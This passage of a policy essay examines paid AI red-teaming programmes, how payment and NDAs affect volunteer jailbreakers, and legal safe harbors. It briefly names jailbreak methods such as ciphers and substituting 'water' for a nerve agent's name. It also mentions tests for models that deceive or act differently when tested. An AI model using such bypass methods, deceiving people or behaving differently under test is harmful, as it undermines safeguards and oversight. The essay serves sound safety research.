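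OpenAI's contest of August 2025 was closer to academic research. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Entrants tested two models that anyone could download. OpenAI wanted flaws nobody had reported before, such as strategic deception, or a model performing differently when it detects a test. Academics already publish papers on these subjects, so a prize like this could draw them away from questions of their own choosing. Weedon complained that OpenAI had not explained how it would act on the findings, which would matter most to people who test because they are worried about harm.

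### Small payments at a hacking conference

In August 2024, 495 people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, who helped judge the entries, received 200 reports and paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000 (*To Err is AI*, 2024). The first event in the series, in 2023, paid no bounties.

Comparing attendance at the two events would be a poor way to measure the effect of money. Many people walked in from the conference, so turnout depended on the room and the timetable. The 2024 entrants also had to argue, with evidence, that the model did not work as documented, which would deter some people whatever the pay.

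The judges at the event at first rejected single prompts that produced a bad answer, because one failure does not prove a systematic flaw. To keep people interested, they began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. They received so many jailbreaks that they stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

One security engineer was frustrated by the early rejections, won some of the $50 awards, and was frustrated again when the rule changed. After several talks with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic flaws and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the small payments.

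Gneezy and Rustichini found that small payments could stop people from trying. Here the payments seem to have kept a beginner going, perhaps because each one showed him that he was making progress. But this is the judges' opinion of one man over two days, and they don't report what he did after the conference.

| Programme | People counted | Money | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | $7,400 | $15 |
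| Gray Swan's first contest, autumn 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | $63 |
| Anthropic's first filter bounty, from 2024 | 183 | $95,000 | $519 |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 | $55,000 | $162 |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | About $86 |
| Gray Swan's hidden-attack contest, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | $86 |

Organisers spread the money unevenly, which the averages don't show. In Anthropic's public challenge, only five of the people counted won anything. The organisers also counted people in different ways, and adding the rows together would count some testers twice. For example, Anthropic (2025) started its second filter bounty with people from the first.

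### How many safety reports OpenAI has rewarded

OpenAI's public safety bounty has been much smaller. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists only six rewarded reports and a start date of July 2025. But OpenAI launched the public programme on 25 March 2026. The July date may be that of one of its earlier private campaigns.

The count of six rewards is plausible. A few days after the launch, DIGIT found two rewarded reports listed on Bugcrowd, the website that hosts the bounty, with an average payment of $500. The post mentions a $25,000 reward for biological jailbreaks, which OpenAI (2026) doubled on 9 July, so the post probably predates the change. If so, the six rewards came within 15 weeks, and the programme was more active than the post suggests.

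The programme was still tiny. The post gives the average payment over the latest three months as $250, the minimum. If the first two reports earned $500 each and the other four $250, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total. By contrast, OpenAI had rewarded 409 reports through its bounty for ordinary security bugs by March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The top reward in the security programme has since risen to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

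Payments of $250 are unlikely to have drawn many volunteers away from other work. But the rewards paid don't reliably show how many people tried. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may already be fairly robust, that few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may accept too few reports. The bounty is unlikely to have discouraged volunteers if few people know about it, but it could have discouraged many if hundreds of people had sent in reports and OpenAI had rejected nearly all of them.

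### Testers who work both for money and for free

Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, told Forbes that he began breaking models on Arena for fun. He was never a full supporter of AI and found it funny to watch a model fail. Over almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. He also came to see the work as important, because people had used AI to steal money and plan shootings.

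Money did not visibly reduce Bettridge's interest, and he gained a second motive. But Forbes describes him starting in a Gray Swan contest, so he may never have been a volunteer in the sense used here. If the prizes introduced him to testing, he is an example of the new effort that pay can bring in. He could also win more money throughout that year, whereas Deci's students lost interest after their payments ended.

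Pliny is a better example of someone who does both paid and free work, and was already taking paid contracts when the free GPT-4o jailbreak came out. Pliny told VentureBeat that publishing jailbreaks was a public service and that "in a way we're helping do their job for them". Developers use this free work. Sharma and colleagues cite Pliny's "God-Mode" jailbreak as an example of the attacks that Anthropic's filters should stop. None of the successful reports in the first bounty relied on that jailbreak.

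Pliny has kept publishing jailbreaks for free while taking paid testing contracts, so paid work doesn't always end free publication. It is unclear how much Pliny would have published without the contracts. The income may have paid for more free time, or the contracts may have taken time that would have gone into more free jailbreaks. Pliny is also unusual in having a famous name to maintain, and each free jailbreak advertises the paid work.

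Reporters and companies also tend to write about people who are still active and doing well. A hobbyist who won $500, stopped enjoying the work and quit would probably not appear in any of these accounts.

### Why turnout cannot measure crowding out

Anthropic recorded 183 testers, 4,720 hours of testing, 113 reports and $95,000 for its first bounty. These figures don't show whether the bounty increased the total amount of testing. It added 4,720 hours if the testers would otherwise have spent that time watching television, but none if they would have spent it on unpaid testing. The total fell if they would have spent those hours on unpaid testing and also tested less afterwards because they had lost interest.

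To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much unpaid testing participants did before the bounty, and how much was done by similar people who were not offered one. None of the programmes has published either figure. Comparing participants before and after the bounty would not be enough, because interest in a new model fades anyway and people's jobs and families change.

Comparing the people Anthropic accepted with those it rejected would be a poor way to measure how pay affects unpaid testing, because the company chose applicants for effort and skill. Those it accepted would probably have done more unpaid testing anyway. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off would be fairer, but would leave out most of the 800 applicants.

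### A lottery for places

A developer with more good applicants than places could solve this problem by drawing lots. It would set a minimum standard and choose at random among everyone who met it. The winners and losers would then be alike on average, so the programme would be the likeliest cause of any later difference in their unpaid work. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Before the draw, all applicants agree to let researchers follow their public accounts, and they record their unpaid testing for three months.
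2. The developer draws lots and runs the paid programme for the winners.
3. During the programme, researchers measure both groups' unpaid hours and public output. A gap at this stage could be displacement.
4. Six months after the last payment, they measure both again. If the winners now do less than the losers and have no other paid testing to occupy them, a loss of motivation becomes more likely.

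Researchers should measure hours as well as output, since a secrecy agreement could stop winners from publishing without reducing their effort, and AI tools could raise output without extra effort. They should also keep every winner in the comparison, including those who never start. Otherwise, they would be comparing the most motivated winners with all of the losers.

Unsuccessful applicants might be disappointed and test less, which would hide a drop in testing among successful applicants. Or they might publish more in the hope of getting in next time, which would make successful applicants look less productive by comparison. Asking unsuccessful applicants about their plans would help researchers judge which was happening.

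The harder problem is finding enough people. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of monthly unpaid hours, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference when there is none at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

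Suppose applicants do an average of 4 unpaid hours a month, with a standard deviation of 6 because a few do far more than the rest. These values are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. A 20 per cent fall would then be 0.8 hours, and by the formula, detecting it would require 2 × 7.84 × 36 / 0.64, or 882 people in each group. The total of 1,764 is more than twice the number who applied to Anthropic's first bounty and about five times the number it counted in the public challenge. If all 800 bounty applicants had entered a lottery for 400 places, the study could have reliably detected only a fall of about 30 per cent or more.

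Even 882 people in each group would be too few if many winners never start. In Anthropic's first bounty, 45 per cent of those invited became active. At that rate, if the programme reduced unpaid work by 20 per cent among active winners and had no effect on the others, the average fall among all winners would be 9 per cent. Detecting that would take about 4,300 people in each group.

If people's unpaid hours before the draw had a correlation of 0.7 with their hours afterwards, researchers could use the earlier records to adjust for this and would need only about half as many people. The developer could also hold a separate draw among the heaviest contributors, so that chance did not put most of them in one group. Several developers could pool their lotteries, or Gray Swan could run one among its 23,000 members, though many of them have already competed for money.

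A lottery would still not measure the effects on people who never applied. The Debian volunteers who cut back in protest had not competed for the paid posts, and a hobbyist who thinks testers should refuse a developer's money would not enter a draw for it. The programme could also affect the losers. If the winners stopped sharing ideas on Discord, the losers would have fewer tricks to try, and both groups might do less unpaid work. Comparing the two groups would then show little or no difference, even though the programme had reduced volunteering across the community.

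To detect this, researchers would have to compare whole communities. For instance, a developer could open its bounty to speakers of some languages a year before others, choosing the order at random, and track public jailbreaking in each language. But people who post in English would be hard to assign to any one group. There may also be only a dozen or so language communities large enough to study, so the study could detect only a very large fall in public jailbreaking.

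## How secrecy terms and access rules affect hobbyists and academics

Secrecy can reduce what the public learns even if testers' motives and hours stay the same. How much the public loses depends on what a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers and what the testers would otherwise have published.

OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks has broad secrecy terms. In April 2026 the company offered $25,000 to the first person who could make GPT-5.5 answer five questions about biological dangers with a single prompt, without setting off its moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) states that the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", the same wording as in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). The NDA applied to everyone who took part, so even people who won nothing could not write about their failed attempts. In July OpenAI doubled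 the reward and made the bounty a permanent private programme, with an NDA for everyone it accepts.

### Who can earn money from a jailbreak

OpenAI invites biology testers it already trusts and selects others from applications that give their name, affiliation and experience. It doesn't select testers this way for its open bounty, but that bounty doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic divides its programmes in much the same way.

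| Programme | Who can take part | Payment for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty (July 2026) | Selected applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $50,000 |
| OpenAI's open safety bounty (March 2026) | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic's filter bounty (May 2025) | Earlier participants and selected applicants | Up to $25,000 |
| Anthropic's open bounty (May 2026) | Anyone outside countries under US sanctions | None |

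In their bounty programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks only from testers they have chosen, although contests such as Gray Swan's are more open. OpenAI's open bounty may reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Anthropic asks anyone else who finds a jailbreak to report it by email. Other developers offered less when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared seven companies in July 2025. Google's bounty excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had none.

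Most hobbyists remain free to publish because nobody offers them a contract. The people who sign OpenAI's NDA are those it considers trustworthy and experienced, and they are probably the ones other testers could have learned the most from.

In 2024 Anthropic planned to open its filter bounty more widely, but in 2025 it said it was keeping the programme invitation-only so that it could give testers timely feedback. It has since opened access for one kind of flaw, jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic promised a HackerOne channel for these jailbreaks. The announcement that the channel had opened mentions no reward.

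Hobbyists who work under a pseudonym and have no affiliation to put on a form are at a disadvantage in selection. They may also find it harder to use the best tools. Anthropic said in an announcement that it expected Fable 5 to refuse help with hacking, red teaming and bug bounties until the company could better limit such help to "known good actors". An employee of a security firm will probably qualify more easily than someone who hunts for bugs at home.

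### What an NDA costs an academic

Publishing papers, getting credit for being first, and producing data that other researchers reuse and cite all help academics win jobs and grants. An NDA as broad as OpenAI's prevents all three. If a rival outside the programme finds the same attack a month later, the rival can publish it, and the academic who signed the NDA cannot prove they found it first.

A bigger prize makes up for an NDA's limits on publishing only if the academic has a fair chance of winning. Suppose a paper is worth $10,000 to a researcher's career, and two months of testing outside the programme has an even chance of producing one, so those months are worth $5,000 on average. A $25,000 prize matches that if the chance of winning is 20 per cent, and a $50,000 prize if it is 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but even a 10 per cent chance may be optimistic, since none of the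 183 active testers in Anthropic's first filter bounty won the full prize. Outside an NDA, a researcher can turn even a failed attack into a paper on how well the safeguards held.

Researchers who care about publishing will tend to stay away from programmes with secrecy terms. This limits how much research the public loses, because those who do join might not have published much anyway. The loss is larger if a programme offers something that researchers cannot get elsewhere. For instance, Anthropic's 2025 bounty let testers attack filters that the company had not yet released.

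Some findings would stay private even without NDAs. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, drew on informal discussions among people who test AI models. They found that researchers unsure how much they could safely release sometimes published late or told only a few close contacts.

Flaws that volunteers report privately can also stay hidden from the public. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and independent databases. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The public therefore loses nothing if an NDA binds a volunteer who would have told only the developer. But nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, so volunteers who use them can often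 still publish a paper on the flaw.

### Pliny's request for Anthropic's data

During Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, Pliny asked the company to release the data it was collecting. Pliny described the dispute that December in *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and John V, who lead the hacker group BT6.

By this account, people on Twitter urged Pliny to try the challenge, and Pliny got through about four of the eight levels with a modified old jailbreak. Then the website stopped showing new questions. Pliny kept resubmitting an old answer, and the site accepted it through to the end. VentureBeat also reported a bug that let people, including Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model.

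Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that nobody had won yet and invited people to keep trying. Pliny, now back at the first level, asked "what's in it for me at this point?" and whether Anthropic would "open source this data set that you're farming from the community for free". Pliny expected the company to respond with a bounty, and it did add $30,000 in prizes. But Pliny refused to compete for them unless Anthropic released the data.

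Sharma and colleagues said from the start that the challenge would help them gather data and improve their filters. Afterwards they described the methods that worked best, such as ciphers or replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". They also published an analysis of the automatic judge, which Pliny had compared to an arcade game with a broken sensor. The judge refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent. They said nothing about releasing the conversations, and Pliny says the company never released them.

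Pliny refused partly on principle, but also admits to not much wanting to start again. Still, Pliny had attacked the filters before a prize was offered and stayed away afterwards. Anthropic might have got more work from a tester like this by promising to share data than by offering money.

Other organisers have accepted Pliny's condition that the data be public. Pliny contributed a set of challenges to HackAPrompt on that understanding, and applies the same rule to partnerships on the Discord server that Pliny founded, which now has about 40,000 members. John V says that several AI security start-ups copy messages from the server to build their products. The volunteers, however, cannot see most of the data that companies collect.

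### When secrecy is justified

A working jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons is dangerous to publish, because anyone can paste it into a chat window. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for the danger of publication in one of its four measures, which scores how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means that researchers who publish a jailbreak raise the official severity of their own finding.

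Developers also need time to fix a flaw. In ordinary software, people who find flaws usually keep the details private for 90 days, and Longpre and colleagues proposed the same period for AI in 2024. Sharma and colleagues say they can rapidly adapt their filters to new attacks. If so, the case for hiding a particular prompt may weaken within weeks. But Anthropic's severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic capability of the model and will take a long time to fix. A fixed deadline would be riskier for these. OpenAI's published summary of its NDA gives no end date for either kind of jailbreak.

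Delayed publication would satisfy at least some volunteers. Pliny said the release of data "can be on delay". Anthropic's open bounty already works roughly like this for ordinary security flaws. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish and will never try to stop them reporting similar flaws to other organisations, but it asks them to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else about the flaw in its own systems. It sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a slow reply could hold up a paper indefinitely.

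Developers could also release the less dangerous part of what they collect. A model's instructions for making a nerve agent should stay secret permanently, but publishing the number of attempts or the prompts that no longer work is much less risky. Gray Swan cautiously published only about 1 per cent of the successful attacks from its late 2025 contest. OpenAI would take even less risk by publishing the account Weedon asked for of how it acted on the findings from its own contest.

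Organisers can avoid much of the problem by giving testers a harmless target, such as getting the model to output a set phrase, as in HackAPrompt. A trick that works on such a target might also get a model to answer a dangerous question, so organisers may need to delay releasing even this data.

Another compromise is to keep an unpaid channel open alongside the paid one, so testers can choose between money and the freedom to publish. Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks could serve this purpose. Since May 2025 the company has also accepted reports from people who come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media.

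However, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate disclosure programme for ordinary security flaws in May and directed everyone to its paid bounty. The public probably lost little, because that bounty allows publication once Anthropic agrees. If a developer replaced its only unpaid channel with a bounty that had the same terms as OpenAI's biology bounty, volunteers would have no official way to report a flaw and then write about it.

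### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Developers' terms of service generally forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so an unpaid tester risks losing an account or even being sued. In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing work. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws.

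The 2024 proposal asked developers for two promises:

- A legal safe harbor: the developer will not sue people who test its models in good faith.
- A technical safe harbor: the developer will try not to suspend their accounts, and will give them a transparent appeal if it does.

In return, testers would report flaws promptly, protect other people's data and keep the details private for an agreed period. Longpre and colleagues also wanted universities or other independent bodies to decide which researchers got access, as the University of Michigan had done for research with Meta's user data. Their evidence came from people who had done testing, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

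A company can promise not to sue testers, but only a government can rule out prosecution. Images of child sexual abuse are the hardest case, because a tester who shows that a model can produce them may commit a crime just by possessing them.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Two years later, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI testing that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if others make claims against them.

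The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't charge people for good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

In Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026, HackerOne's field for the AI safe harbor is blank, so the company had apparently not adopted it by then. Anthropic does promise in the policy not to sue people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre and colleagues said in 2024 that ending this kind of sole discretion was the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. The promise covers only legal action and doesn't mention account suspensions.

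Anthropic generally presumes good faith in people who meet a list of conditions, including testing for the "sole purpose" of finding flaws and reporting them to the company. Taken literally, that excludes most of the volunteers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. Someone who tests for fun or to publish a paper has another purpose. Anthropic may well be more generous in practice, but the wording could still concern a cautious university lawyer.

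Paid programmes have made unpaid testing safer in some ways. HackerOne based its AI safe harbor on one it had written for ordinary software. If a developer adopts the AI version, it also protects unpaid testers. But the protection usually covers only testing that the programme's rules allow. In 2024 most safe harbors covered traditional security flaws, such as access to other people's accounts, but not jailbreaks.

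People in OpenAI's biology bounty have permission to ask a model dangerous questions, but a hobbyist who asks the same questions without permission may look to the company like somebody planning an attack. Fear of a ban could push volunteers into joining paid programmes and signing NDAs, even if they don't care about the money. A developer could prevent this by giving unpaid testers the same permission without requiring an NDA. The known bans are individual cases from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect today is unclear.

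Anonymous reporting offers some protection, but only three of the 12 systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey allow it. Academics who report anonymously also give up the credit. The *FLARE-AI* system lets people write a report anonymously and, if they wish, send it to several developers and databases at once. It provides no legal protection, and Longpre and colleagues still call safe harbors essential. They have yet to measure whether the system leads to more reports.

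### Whether paid testers stay independent

Payment could affect what testers say even if they are free to publish, since anyone who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften their criticism. Developers also choose whom to hire. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, but they did not measure whether this was true. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI decides which members of its network of outside testers to use for each job, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Testers who work so little might stay silent for fear of losing access, but are unlikely to do so for the income.

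According to John V, BT6 asks its clients to release their data, but some would rather forgo the test. The group usually gives in because its members want access to the newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be," he told the Latent Space podcast. The podcast's programme notes make the group sound stricter, as if it had no interest in work whose data it couldn't release.

In this case, testers accept secrecy out of curiosity, the motive that payment is supposed to weaken. A developer with an unreleased model could get some of them to agree to the same secrecy for very little money.

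Pliny tries to avoid contracts that involve restricting a model's personality, and prefers to look for flaws that might let an AI agent leak somebody's credit card details. Pliny also accepts donations and grants, and says that people have offered "a lot of temptation" over the past couple of years. These statements come from a friendly interview with two people known for their independence. They help show which jobs the two will take, but not whether a client's money has ever softened their findings.

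Outsiders can judge a tester's independence better if they can repeat the test. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected the claim partly based on its own review of recent usage, which outsiders would find hard to check. A paid tester under an NDA could not have made the claim in public. A developer could instead pay for tests but let a university choose the testers, and give the testers a contractual right to publish after 90 days. The testers could then criticise the developer without worrying that it would leave them out of the next round.
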